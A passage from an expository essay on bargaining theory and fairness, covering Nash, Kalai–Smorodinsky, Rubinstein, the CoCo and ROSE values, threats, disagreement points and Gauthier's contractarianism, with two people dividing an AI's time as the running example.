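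They also point out that when people divide a single good with constant or diminishing returns, simply cutting it in half meets all their conditions. Ann and Bob are in this position:

| Rule | What the rule does | Ann's share | Ann's share if we double Bob's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Maximizes the total utility | 0.75 | 0 |
| Nash | Maximizes the product of gains | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equalizes fractions of the best possible gain | 0.618 | 0.618 |
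| Egalitarian | Equalizes gains | 0.618 | 0.828 |
| Even split | Equalizes time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The even split is efficient here and does not depend on anyone's utility scale. Nash's approach excludes it because his rule can only use the utilities, which don't show how many hours each person gets.

### Options that nobody would choose

Suppose a law requires any agreement to leave Bob at least a third of the AI's time. Nash's rule still gives Ann two thirds, which is now the most she can get, while Bob gets 58% of his best possible gain. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the law lowers Ann's share from 0.618 to 0.48, even though the original division is still allowed.

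Nash defended his condition by imagining that the bargainers limit their own options. If Ann and Bob would settle on two thirds for Ann anyway, they should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue any division that gives her more. That promise would put them in the same position as the law does, so the law should make no difference either.

Critics can reply that people use extreme options as bargaining chips. Ann might offer to drop her demand for all of the time if Bob drops his. If the law takes away only Ann's extreme options, she has less to trade.

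*Bargaining and Justice* (1985) also argues against both the condition and an older bargaining model by the economist Frederik Zeuthen that leads to the same product rule. Gauthier later based a theory of morality on a rule close to Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, treats the condition as a claim about how people negotiate. Suppose the rules of a negotiation are fixed, and the parties get their disagreement utilities if their strategies lead to an outcome that isn't feasible. Suppose also that they have reached an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A law that then forbids some other outcomes only removes alternatives that either party might have switched to, so the old strategies are still in equilibrium and lead to the same deal.

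Other bargaining procedures lead to different outcomes. Hervé Moulin designed one that results in Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Each party names a probability, and whoever names the higher one proposes a deal. If the other party accepts, a referee holds a lottery that puts the deal into effect with that probability and otherwise leaves both with no deal. If the other party refuses, they can make a counterproposal on the same terms, and a second refusal ends the bargaining. Binmore considers this procedure unnatural, since nobody has explained where the referee comes from or why the parties would obey the rules. But he also denies that any bargaining solution is right regardless of the procedure, which means that rationality and preferences alone do not determine the outcome.

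### Does rationality require symmetry?

Nash wrote in 1950 that the symmetry condition expresses equal bargaining skill. But perfectly rational people cannot differ in skill, so there is no need to assume they are equally skilled. Binmore notes that Nash later corrected the remark.

Without symmetry, the other conditions allow a whole family of rules. Each rule raises Ann's gain to a positive power α and Bob's to a positive power β, which economists call bargaining powers, before multiplying them. In the example, Ann gets a share of 2α/(2α + β). She gets two thirds if the powers are equal, half if Bob's is twice hers, and four fifths if hers is twice Bob's. Any division that gives both of them something can result from some choice of powers, so the conditions don't determine the division, just as Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights.

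Whether a bargaining problem looks the same from both sides depends on what we compare. This matters because a natural defence of symmetry is that, if the problem looks the same from both sides, there is no reason for one person to gain more. Chen and Maskin describe two people who divide one unit of a good. The first gets half of their maximum utility from a quarter of the good, while the second needs three quarters to get half of theirs. The feasible set is symmetric, since it contains every pair of non-negative utilities that add up to 1 or less. Nash's condition therefore gives the first person a quarter of the good and the second three quarters. Cutting the good in half also treats them symmetrically, but gives them utilities of two thirds and one third. Rationality does not settle whether to equalize the utilities or the amounts of the good.

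### Taking turns to make offers

Nash also modelled the negotiation itself. In his demand game, two people make demands at the same time, and they get what they asked for only if the demands are compatible. If Bob demands 60% of the AI's time, Ann can do no better than demand 40%, and vice versa, so this division is an equilibrium. So is every other efficient division. Nash showed that a little uncertainty about which demands are compatible removes most of these equilibria and leaves only outcomes close to the one with the highest product of utility gains.

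In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a more natural model, which Binmore uses to defend Nash's rule. Ann and Bob take turns proposing a division until one of them accepts, and a deal is worth less to both if they reach it later. Bob can refuse Ann's offer and make a counteroffer. If he could only accept or reject a single offer, Ann could claim almost everything, because his threat to refuse a small share would not be credible.

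Say that each round of delay reduces the value of any deal to 90% of what it was. Let *p* be the share Ann claims when she makes the offer, and *q* the share Bob leaves her when he does. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

- Ann's offer makes Bob indifferent between accepting now and getting his own proposal a round later, so √(1 − *p*) = 0.9√(1 − *q*).
- Bob's offer makes Ann indifferent in the same way, so *q* = 0.9*p*.

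*p* is about 0.70 and *q* is about 0.63. Ann does better if she goes first, but this advantage shrinks as the rounds get shorter. If a round of delay reduces utilities by only 1%, the shares are 0.670 and 0.663. In the limit, Ann gets two thirds whoever starts.

This is Nash's division, as the two equations show. If we multiply Ann's and Bob's utilities under each proposal, the factors of 0.9 cancel and the two products are equal. The division with the highest product lies between the two proposals, so they approach it as they move closer together. Rubinstein proved that the model has only one equilibrium in which every threat is credible. The argument for Nash's outcome therefore doesn't have to assume symmetry or independence of irrelevant alternatives as separate principles.

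It does have to assume that Ann and Bob are equally patient. If delay reduces Ann's utility twice as fast as Bob's, she has half his bargaining power and gets only half of the AI's time. If delay reduces Bob's utility twice as fast as hers, she gets 80%. Even when they are equally patient, Bob gets just a third, because his utility is the square root of his share of the time. He would give up about 2% of his share to avoid losing 1% of his utility, while Ann would give up only 1% of her share to avoid the same loss.

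The model plausibly explains why someone who urgently needs a deal gets a worse one. A worker with no savings may accept a low wage because the employer can wait. But it is hard to see why the worker's urgency should make the low wage fair.

### Averaging over who you might be

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant defends the product rule by returning to the veil of ignorance instead of relying on a bargaining process. Someone who doesn't know whether they will be Ann or Bob could average the two utilities, as Harsanyi's observer does, or look only at the lower one, as maximin requires. Both methods depend on how we scale the utilities, which Garrabrant illustrates with two *Sesame Street* characters. If Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from every cookie, maximizing the average means spending almost everything on cookies. If Oscar the Grouch hates everything and gets hardly any utility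 even from the best world, maximin means spending almost everything on him.

Garrabrant proposes a geometric average instead. With two equally likely identities, this is the square root of the product of their utilities, so it is highest where Nash's product is highest. Rescaling one person's utility by a positive factor multiplies every average by the same number. This leaves the ranking unchanged, so neither monster can influence it through the scale of its utilities. The method still needs a zero point for each person and a probability of being each person. Garrabrant doesn't think these probabilities should be equal, since some of the people we might be may never exist.

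In a sense, the product rule also reconciles the other two. On the scales from Nash's proof, each person has a utility of 1 when Ann gets two thirds of the time. This division has both the highest sum and the highest minimum, so a utilitarian and a follower of maximin who used these scales would agree on it.

One reader asked whether Nash's outcome is the only one that can reconcile the two approaches in this way. Garrabrant conceded that with three or more people there can be others, unless we also require everyone to end up with the same utility. Another reader objected that utility functions are models of people, and that modellers can disagree about what someone really wants, so the veil is less neutral than it looks. A third questioned the aim of satisfying everyone's preferences. If almost all agents wanted paperclips but felt nothing, someone who cares about well-being might see no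 reason to make paperclips for them, except as part of a bargain.

Garrabrant's method also conflicts with Harsanyi's premise that the observer maximizes expected utility. An observer who does so takes an ordinary average over every kind of uncertainty, whereas Garrabrant's method takes an ordinary average over what might happen in the world but a geometric one over who the observer might be. Like the product formula for the kidney case, it therefore ranks a coin toss above giving the kidney to the first patient outright, even though the observer has a 50% chance of getting the kidney either way. Someone who shares Diamond's view of fair lotteries may welcome this result, but it follows from a view about fairness, not from rational choice under uncertainty.

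### Predicting bargains and judging them

Binmore thinks it is a mistake to look for fairness in Nash's rule, because ethical decisions require interpersonal comparisons and Nash's conditions exclude them. On his view, the rule predicts what rational people would agree to under ideal conditions, and whether we like the result is irrelevant.

The economist John Roemer gave an example in which Nash's rule seems unfair. Two people must agree on the odds of a lottery in which either the first wins a silver dollar or the second wins a Rolls-Royce. If they can't agree, neither gets anything. Nash's rule recommends a fair coin toss, but Roemer thought the first person should get much better odds. The philosopher Brian Barry wasn't convinced when he reviewed Roemer's book in *Justice for the symbolically inclined* (Times Higher Education, 1996). The first person has little to lose if the talks fail,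 but also little to gain by holding out. Barry thought the case too peculiar for our intuitions about bargaining to be reliable.

The example is more troubling as a question about fairness. If the dollar is replaced with a bar of chocolate and the car with a drug that would save the second person's life, Nash's rule still gives a fair coin toss, because it can use only the fact that each person prefers their own prize to nothing.

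Roemer (1994), in *Introduction to Part III*, argues more generally that because bargaining theory considers only the possible utilities, it cannot represent property rights, which are central to many disputes about distribution. For instance, Ann may have built the AI herself, or she and Bob may have found it together. Nash's rule gives the same answer in both cases if the feasible set and the disagreement point are the same.

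De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, lists five different problems with the same feasible set, including these:

- Two people can share up to $4, and each cares only about the expected amount of money. Nash's rule gives them $2 each.
- One person can get up to $16 and the other up to $4, and the first person's utility is the square root of the money. Nash's rule gives them $4 and $2.
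- Two people divide four apples and four bananas. One cares only about the number of pieces, while the other prefers a balanced mixture. Nash's rule gives them two of each fruit.

In every case, the feasible utilities are those that add up to 4 or less, so the rule gives both people a utility of 2. Symmetry seems obviously right for the first problem, but much less so for the second, where the two people are in very different positions.

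*Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (1990) proves that Nash's conditions "hardly restrict" the result if we apply them to the actual options and preferences instead of the utilities. We can take any finite list of bargaining problems and pick any efficient outcome for each, and some rule that satisfies all of Nash's conditions will make exactly those choices, as long as they don't directly contradict one of the conditions. The uniqueness of Nash's solution therefore depends heavily on the assumption that only utilities matter.

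De Clippel restores uniqueness by adding the condition that the outcome should not depend on how people rank infeasible options. This is quite a natural assumption for predicting bargains, and it holds for the equilibrium of any negotiation that can end only in feasible outcomes. But as a principle of fairness, it has the same weakness as Arrow's condition, as Pearce's example of the toys and the sick child illustrates.

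The philosopher Thomas Scanlon agreed with Roemer's criticism. In *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), he argues that principles of justice have to mention particular goods and interests, such as education or the freedom to practise a religion. If we looked only at utility, we might have to compensate people whose religion makes them feel guilty. Scanlon finds this odd, since believers hold to their religion because they think it is right, and they do not regard its burdens as bad luck.

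According to Barry's review, Roemer concluded that we can use a bargaining solution to determine what is just only if we first build a great many ethical constraints into the bargaining situation. We could then derive the result more clearly from the constraints themselves.

In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti derives Nash's rule while keeping independence of scale but replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with a fairly modest principle. The principle is that an outcome is unjust if another feasible outcome would be better for everyone, possibly after people swap places. For example, independence of scale lets us multiply Bob's utilities by 1.31. Giving Ann three quarters of the time then yields 0.75 for her and 0.655 for him, while giving her two thirds yields 0.667 for her and 0.756 for him. Both the higher and the lower utility are greater in the second division, so the principle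 rules out the first.

This derivation starts from a widely accepted idea of justice, so it is an alternative to treating Nash's rule as only a prediction. But the idea is attractive because swapping two people's positions shouldn't matter morally, and that presupposes that we can compare the positions. The swap rules out giving Ann three quarters only after we multiply Bob's original numbers by 1.31, and nothing about Ann or Bob makes that the right scale for comparing them.

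## Disagreement points and threats

All the bargaining solutions in the previous section take the disagreement point as given. Suppose that without a deal Ann could keep 40% of the AI's time and Bob would get none. Her utility at the disagreement point then rises from 0 to 0.4. Nash's rule now maximizes (*x* − 0.4)√(1 − *x*), which gives her 80% of the time instead of two thirds. Her share rises from 62% to 77% under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and from 62% to 82% under the egalitarian rule. All three rules divide only the gains over the disagreement point, so Ann keeps what she has there and gets part of the rest.

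As Roemer's criticism implies, these rules give the same result whether Ann paid for that part of the hardware or stole Bob's password. A bargaining solution can therefore be no fairer than its disagreement point, which somebody has to choose first.

### Where to start

Suppose that Ann and Bob each use the AI for 30% of the time at present, and that it stands idle for the rest. If talks fail, this arrangement will end, and Ann will keep 40% while Bob gets nothing. Ann could also publish Bob's private messages, which would cost her nothing but lower his utility to −1. The choice of disagreement point then changes Nash's answer considerably:

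| Disagreement point | Ann's utility there | Bob's utility there | Ann's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI stands idle | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Status quo | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Each acts alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A coin toss decides who gets everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Ann keeps 40% and publishes the messages | 0.4 | −1 | 0.95 |

Anyone who uses the status quo as the disagreement point has to assume that people are entitled to what they have now. If they aren't, a thief could demand compensation for returning what he stole. Using what each person could do alone avoids this problem, but it assumes that nobody has a claim to anyone else's help. Bob can do nothing alone, so he gets only a fifth of the time under this second approach.

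Another candidate for the disagreement point is the equilibrium that people would reach without cooperating. For Ann and Bob this is the same as acting alone, since Ann gains nothing by publishing the messages. The two differ in Gauthier's example of polluting factories, because a factory on its own would suffer nobody else's smoke, but if they all operate without an agreement, they all pollute. Bargaining from that equilibrium favours the factories that hardly mind the smoke.

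A game may also have more than one equilibrium. If Braithwaite's two musicians don't cooperate, Luke may play while Matthew keeps quiet, or the reverse, and neither could then do better by switching. Both outcomes are efficient, so starting from either leaves nothing to bargain over. Braithwaite instead started from both playing at once, and from there Nash's rule would let Luke play 7% of the time. Starting from both keeping quiet, the outcome Matthew dislikes most, would raise Luke's share to 31%.

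A random dictator lottery, which picks one person to get their way, gives everyone an equal chance of power, but as a disagreement point it favours people who would use that power to hurt others. If Ann would humiliate Bob after winning, but he would leave her in peace, Bob has more to fear from the lottery and so has to concede more to avoid it.

### Choosing a threat

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to cases where threats play a role. Each person first commits to what they will do if talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point for Nash's usual rule. People choose their threats for their effect on the deal, even if they would hate to carry them out.

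Treutlein gives a small game in which this pays. The labels for the options are added here, and the first player's utility comes first in each pair:

| | Second player helps | Second player acts selfishly | Second player does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player helps** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **First player acts selfishly** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without an agreement, both players act selfishly and each gets a utility of 3. If bargaining starts there, Nash's rule picks mutual help, which gives each player 4. But suppose the second player threatens to do harm if talks fail. Carrying out the threat would lower the second player's utility from 3 to 2 and the first player's from 3 to −3. If bargaining starts from this point, Nash's rule picks a gamble with a 75% chance of utilities (2, 5) and a 25% chance of (4, 4), with the first player's utility listed first. The expected utilities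 are 2.5 and 4.75, so the first player expects less than the 3 they would have had if nobody had negotiated.

Nash supported this theory with two further conditions. One of them, that having fewer options never helps a person, is doubtful. In the game of chicken, two people drive straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel cannot swerve, so any sensible opponent will. If the car had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that this driver sometimes swerve.

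The theory also assumes that people can commit to threats they would not want to carry out. Treutlein doubts that humans can usually do this, and thinks that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion anyway. Abreu and Pearce (2015) find in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcement is much less of a problem when two people deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. Refusing to give in also has difficulties. In the game of chicken, each driver can describe the other's refusal to swerve as a threat, so they crash if both refuse to yield to threats.

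Even if Nash correctly predicted what threats achieve, this would not make the result just. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's view that threat advantage "is not the basis of political justice". Rawls thought a fair agreement between free and equal people must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. In Treutlein's game, the second player gets more only because they can hurt the first, and it is hard to think of a moral principle that would reward this.

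### The CoCo value

Threats have an especially clear role when people can pay each other. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out that the main theories of bargaining and arbitration then all recommend the same outcome if each person's utility is simply the money they end up with. Kalai and Kalai call this outcome the cooperative-competitive or "CoCo" value.

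In their example, two people sell hot dogs in a beach town. Call them Carla and Dan. Carla makes $3 per customer and Dan makes $1. The beach has 200 customers a day and the airport has 80, and if both sellers choose the same place, each serves half the customers there. Their daily profits in dollars, with Carla's first, are:

| | Dan at the airport | Dan at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Carla at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
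| **Carla at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make $400 between them. The best arrangement is for Carla to have the beach to herself while Dan goes to the airport, which makes $680. To work out how they should share this money, Kalai and Kalai split the game into two parts:

1. In the cooperative part, both sellers get the average of their profits in each cell. They have the same interests here, so they choose the cell with the highest average, $340.
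2. In the competitive part, Carla gets half the difference between her profit and Dan's, and Dan gets the same amount with the opposite sign. What one gains, the other loses. Each does best by going to the beach, where Carla gets $100 and Dan gets −$100.
3. Adding the two parts gives Carla $440 and Dan $240. Carla therefore takes the beach, makes $600 and pays Dan $160 to go to the airport.

The competitive part is never played and only determines the payment. Another way to reach the same numbers is to start from the $300 and $100 they would make if both went to the beach, and split the extra $280 equally.

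The CoCo value looks less sensible if Dan can also sabotage Carla's cart, which would cost her $200 and gain him nothing. The cooperative part stays the same, since sabotage only lowers the total. In the competitive part, sabotage is a good move for Dan and reduces Carla's $100 to zero, so the CoCo value is now $340 each. Dan gets an extra $100 for not sabotaging the cart, half the damage he could have done. If he could do $2,000 of damage, he would get $1,240, and Carla would have to pay him more than she makes.

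Diffractor concludes in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the CoCo value gives people a reason to invent ever nastier ways to hurt each other. Kalai and Kalai had shown that it is the only rule that meets five conditions, and Diffractor traces the problem to the condition that a person never loses by gaining an option. Kalai and Kalai defend this condition by imagining an arbiter who wants people to reveal all their options, since some may raise the total. This is a good reason to reward Dan for mentioning the airport, but not for mentioning sabotage.

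The CoCo value also relies on a comparison between people. Adding Carla's dollars to Dan's treats a dollar as equally important to both, which is questionable if one of them is much poorer.

### Removing the reward for threats

Diffractor first considered starting from an equilibrium and splitting the gains equally. Dan gains nothing by sabotaging the cart, so he would not do it if talks failed, and Carla would still get $440 and Dan $240. But if Dan enjoyed sabotage as much as an extra dollar, he would do it if talks failed. The starting point would then shift against Carla, and Dan's total would rise by about $100, to about $340. One reader suggested using whatever actually happens when talks break down as the starting point, but pointed out that nobody can observe this if people always reach a deal.

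Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, avoids this sudden jump. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". It averages two imagined negotiations, in which a different person commits first:

- Carla commits to the beach. Dan could make $100 by joining her there, so she has to leave him at least that. With Dan at the airport they make $680, and Carla gets $580 of it.
- Dan commits to the beach. Carla could make $300 by joining him, so he has to leave her that much. If she goes to the airport instead, they make $440, and Dan can claim the remaining $140. Carla then proposes the better plan in which she has the beach and he has the airport. She still gives him $140 and keeps $540.

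On average, Carla gets $560 and Dan gets $120. Dan's ability to do $200 of damage does not change this. When Carla commits first, Dan acts in his own interest, and sabotage gains him nothing. If Dan commits first to the beach and to sabotage, Carla would accept $200 less, but there is also $200 less to share, so he can still claim only $140. Even if he enjoyed sabotage as much as an extra dollar, his average would rise by only about a dollar.

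Threats that depend on what the other person does can still benefit the person who makes them. If Dan commits to going to the beach, and to sabotaging Carla's cart only if she goes there too, the most she can make is $240, at the airport. Dan can then claim $200, which raises his average to $150. Doing more damage would not raise it further, so Diffractor calls the method threat-resistant rather than threat-proof.

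The method can also treat ordinary bargaining as a threat. Suppose a baker will throw away a loaf unless a customer buys it, and the customer would pay up to $4. The CoCo value splits the $4 equally. The ROSE value gives almost all of it to the customer, because the baker gains nothing by throwing the loaf away and so should accept a cent. If they negotiate before the baker buys the ingredients, the price covers the ingredients but leaves almost no profit. Anyone who thinks the baker deserves more has to explain why refusing to sell bread is a fair bargaining tactic when threatening to sabotage a cart is not.

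When people cannot pay each other, the ROSE method introduces an imaginary currency. Its exchange rate is the rate at which one person's utility can be traded for the other's at a given outcome. That outcome is a ROSE outcome if the average of the two negotiations in this currency leads back to it. If Ann could keep 40% of the AI's time alone, the method gives her 73%. Her share depends on what she could keep alone, but not on whether she can threaten to publish Bob's messages.

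However, the answer may no longer be unique. In the earlier example, the AI has three plans. One gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, another does the reverse, and a compromise gives each of them 0.75. The compromise is a ROSE outcome, but so is a gamble with a one-third chance of Ann's favourite plan and a two-thirds chance of the compromise, which gives Ann 0.83 and Bob 0.5. The corresponding gamble in Bob's favour is also a ROSE outcome. Ann and Bob then have to bargain over which ROSE outcome to choose. Diffractor suggests applying the method again to this smaller disagreement, and expects repeated rounds to bring them close to agreement, but has not proved that they will.

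### Bargaining between moral views

Some philosophers have used bargaining theory to advise people who are unsure which moral theory is true. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat the theories as bargainers and use a person's confidence in each theory as its bargaining power. Since the bargaining is only a metaphor, no fact about the world determines what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They consider several disagreement points, including the worst available result by each theory's standards, a random dictator, and doing nothing, but find none uniquely compelling.

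One of their examples shows how easily the choice affects a decision. A grant-maker is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient creatures do:

| Proposal | Value if all sentient creatures matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets that promote veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Random tests of chemicals on rats | −50 | 0 |

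Suppose that both views get equal weight and the disagreement point consists of the lowest value each assigns to any proposal. Without the rat tests, that point is (10, 0), and Nash's rule selects eradicating the disease. Adding the tests lowers the point to (−50, 0), and the rule then selects cash transfers. But neither view ranks the tests above any other proposal, so adding them should not affect the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring such proposals when setting the disagreement point.

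A disagreement point that is bad enough for one theory can even lead Nash's rule to pick the favourite option of a theory that the person hardly believes. Suppose someone is 99% confident in one theory and 1% confident in another. Each theory assigns 1 to its own favourite option and 0 to the other's favourite. If the 99% theory assigns −200 to the disagreement point and the 1% theory assigns it 0, Nash's rule picks the 1% theory's favourite. The 99% theory already gains 200 from that option, so the further gain of 1 from its own favourite would make little difference to the product.

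Researchers who built a "moral parliament", a model that divides a charity budget among competing moral views, met the same problem in practice. They reported that the results of Nash bargaining were very sensitive to the disagreement point, and that real bargains could be quite rare for plausible choices of that point. They first assumed that if talks failed, each view's supporters would spend their own share of the budget as they preferred. Each view often had projects that suited it so well that any compromise would have been worse for someone. When the researchers set the disagreement point at a neutral zero instead, compromises appeared, but supporters of many views would have preferred to spend their own share.

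They also gave an example in which option A is worth 2 more than the status quo on one view and 10 more on another, while option B is worth 4 and 6 more. Nash's rule selects B because the product of its gains is 24, compared with 20 for A. If bargaining starts instead from the worst possible future, the gains change. That future is 10,000 units worse than the status quo on the first view, which counts everyone's suffering, but only 2 units worse on the second, which covers only local matters. The products become about 120,000 for A and 80,000 for B, so Nash's rule selects A. The first view loses influence because it has so much to gain from any deal.

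### What a fair starting point requires

A natural reply is that these difficulties come from bad disagreement points, and that we can specify a fair one. In the passages Otsuka discusses, Rawls measured everyone's gains relative to an equal division of income and wealth. He rejected present holdings as a starting point because they depend so much on luck.

For Ann and Bob, the obvious counterpart is an equal division of the AI's time. This is already efficient, so they have nothing left to bargain over, and the choice of starting point alone determines that each gets half. Rawls's case is different because he thought some inequality could make everyone richer, for instance by paying people to train for skilled jobs. A bargaining rule would then divide the gains, but only after people had accepted equality as the starting point.

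Accepting equality requires the moral judgement that Ann and Bob have equal claims to the AI, whatever each could get alone. That judgement is plausible if they found the AI together, but less so if Ann spent years building it. Accepting equality also requires judging whether to divide time or utility equally.

A more modest reply is to keep each person's real alternatives and exclude only threats. Bob can then object to Ann publishing his messages without claiming half of the AI. But as Treutlein notes, the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on a default outcome. Ann's offer not to publish the messages is extortion only if Bob is entitled to keep them private, and her offer to share the AI is generous only if she is entitled to withhold it. Excluding threats therefore requires a view of who is entitled to what. Gauthier tried to derive such a view from rational choice, with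 a rule against improving one's position by making someone else worse off.

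## Gauthier's attempt to base morality on rational agreement

That rule is part of a larger theory, which Gauthier set out in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The theory has to explain what rational people would agree to, what they may bring to the bargain, and why they should keep the agreement when breaking it would benefit them. The bargain is imaginary. In the 1983 lectures that previewed the book, Gauthier described the bargainers as ideally rational, so none of them can get more by haggling better. Unlike people behind Rawls's veil, they know their own talents and interests. But they choose their principles before any social institutions exist, so they can't use wealth or rank from an existing society. We can then judge a real institution by whether it fits the principles they would choose.

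### The smallest possible concession

The bargainers first work out the most each of them can claim, which is the best outcome for that person that leaves nobody else worse off than with no deal. Any agreement gives most people less than that, and Gauthier measured what they give up as a fraction of their largest possible gain. If someone's utility is *d* without a deal, *m* if they get their full claim and *u* under the agreement, their relative concession is (*m* − *u*)/(*m* − *d*), as Uzan-Milofsky explains in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006).

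Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession selects the agreement whose largest relative concession is as small as possible. If Ann and Bob get nothing without a deal, each could gain at most 1:

| Ann's share of the time | Ann's concession | Bob's concession | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 29% | 50% |
| 0.618 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 0.667 | 33% | 42% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 50% | 50% |

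At a share of 0.618 both concede 38%, and any other division makes one of them concede more. For two people, the principle therefore gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule.

In the 1979 article, Gauthier argued that equally rational people must accept this principle. Ann and Bob can't reach a deal unless one of them concedes at least 38%. If it were irrational for Ann to concede that much, it would be irrational for Bob too, and they would never agree. But both have reason to agree, so a concession of 38% must be rational. A larger concession can't be rational, because neither of them needs to make one.

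But this argument works equally well for other ways of measuring concessions. Suppose we measure them in hours. Ann and Bob can each claim all of the AI's time, and any division makes one of them give up at least half of it. The same reasoning then leads to an even split. Rubinstein's bargainers are also equally rational, and they end up giving Ann close to two thirds. So even if equal rationality requires equal concessions, it doesn't determine which concessions are equal.

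Gauthier argued separately that the principle is fair. The fraction of the possible gain that a person receives is 1 minus their relative concession, so the principle also makes the smallest such fraction as large as possible. He thought people take unfair advantage of someone who has to accept a smaller fraction than anyone needs to accept.

Uzan-Milofsky reports that in Braithwaite's example of the two musicians, Gauthier's principle lets Matthew play 56% of the time, compared with 93% under Nash's rule. But these figures come from different starting points. If bargaining starts from both men playing at once, Nash's rule gives Matthew 93% and Gauthier's principle would give him 64%. The 56% figure fits a start from silence, where Nash's rule would give him 69%. The choice of starting point therefore accounts for a good part of the difference.

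### What people may bring to the bargain

Uzan-Milofsky quotes Gauthier's view that a fair bargaining process cannot correct an unfair starting point and would only pass the unfairness on. Gauthier therefore added the Lockean proviso, which draws on John Locke's theory of property and Robert Nozick's later version of it. The proviso forbids people from improving their position by making someone else worse off, unless they must do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. "Worse off" means worse off than if the two had never interacted.

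Suppose again that Ann can keep 40% of the AI's time without a deal, while Bob would get none. If she paid for that part of the hardware, she would have it even if Bob didn't exist, so she may bargain from there. The principle then gives her 77% of the time. If she can keep it only because she stole Bob's password, the proviso moves the starting point back to zero and her share falls to 62%. Without the proviso, a bargaining solution would give her the same share in both cases.

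It also separates threats from ordinary trade. A baker who refuses to sell a loaf leaves the customer no worse off than if there were no baker. But if the hot dog seller Dan sabotages Carla's cart, she is worse off than if he didn't exist, so he can't demand payment for leaving it alone. Dan can still compete with her, even though his presence at the beach costs her $300 a day. Without Carla he could make $200, but if he had to stay away he would make only $80, and the exception allows him to avoid that $120 loss.

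The same exception produces an odd result for Gauthier's polluting factories. A factory with no neighbours would discharge its waste into the air for free, so having to pay for clean disposal would leave it worse off than if it had no neighbours. The exception therefore seems to let it go on polluting until it and its neighbours agree otherwise.

The more basic question is why a self-interested person should accept the proviso at all. Gauthier answered that people who agree to something only under coercion have no reason to keep to it once the coercion ends. Rational people should therefore be willing to keep only those agreements that are at least nearly fair. If others know this, they have less to gain by stealing passwords before the talks begin.

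But the stronger party can be stubborn too. Suppose Ann has stolen the password, and Bob refuses any deal that gives her more than 62%, while Ann refuses any deal that gives her less than 77%. Either split would be better for both of them than no deal, so each can hope that the other will give in. If we say that Ann should give in because she is a thief, we rely on a moral judgement about theft, which is the kind of judgement the theory was supposed to derive.

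In 1979, Gauthier had excluded the proviso from the part of justice that he thought rational choice could support. Uzan-Milofsky goes further and argues that the whole bargain has a moral bias. Gauthier's bargainers don't bluff or threaten, and they are all willing to make concessions in order to cooperate. This in effect gives them equal bargaining power, so the impartiality of the result is already built into the assumptions about the bargainers.

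### Keeping the agreement

Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement after the other side has kept it. Hume described a "sensible knave" who "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions", and admitted that it would be hard to find an answer to convince such a person. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) traces Gauthier's answer back to Hobbes, whose reply to the Foole already contrasts two kinds of agents.

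Gauthier compared people with different dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, given what others do. A constrained maximiser does her part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if she expects the others to do theirs, even when cheating would bring her more utility. If she expects someone to cheat, she behaves like a straightforward maximiser towards them.

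Suppose the two soldiers from the prisoner's dilemma can see each other's dispositions. If both are constrained maximisers, both stay and each gets a utility of 2. If either is a straightforward maximiser, both flee and each gets 1. A soldier therefore never does worse, and sometimes does better, by becoming a constrained maximiser. In the 1983 lectures, Gauthier stressed that this doesn't depend on reputation and would hold even for people who faced such a situation only once.

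The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that an early version of the argument treated people's characters as transparent. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier assumed only that people are "translucent", so others can judge their dispositions fairly well but not with certainty. Constrained maximisers will then sometimes miss a chance to cooperate, and straightforward maximisers will sometimes exploit them. In the early version, Gauthier had also written as if any chance of cooperating made constraint worthwhile. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) objects that the chance must be large enough to outweigh the risk of exploitation.

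To see how large, we can divide the soldiers' utilities by 3. Each soldier then gets 1/3 if both defect and 2/3 if both cooperate. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits one of them. In all other encounters, both sides defect.

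- A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 over mutual defection if she cooperates successfully, which has probability *rp*. She loses 1/3 if someone exploits her, which has probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Her expected utility is 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.
- A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 over mutual defection if he exploits someone, which has probability *rq*. His expected utility is 1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

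Constraint therefore pays only if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*, or

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

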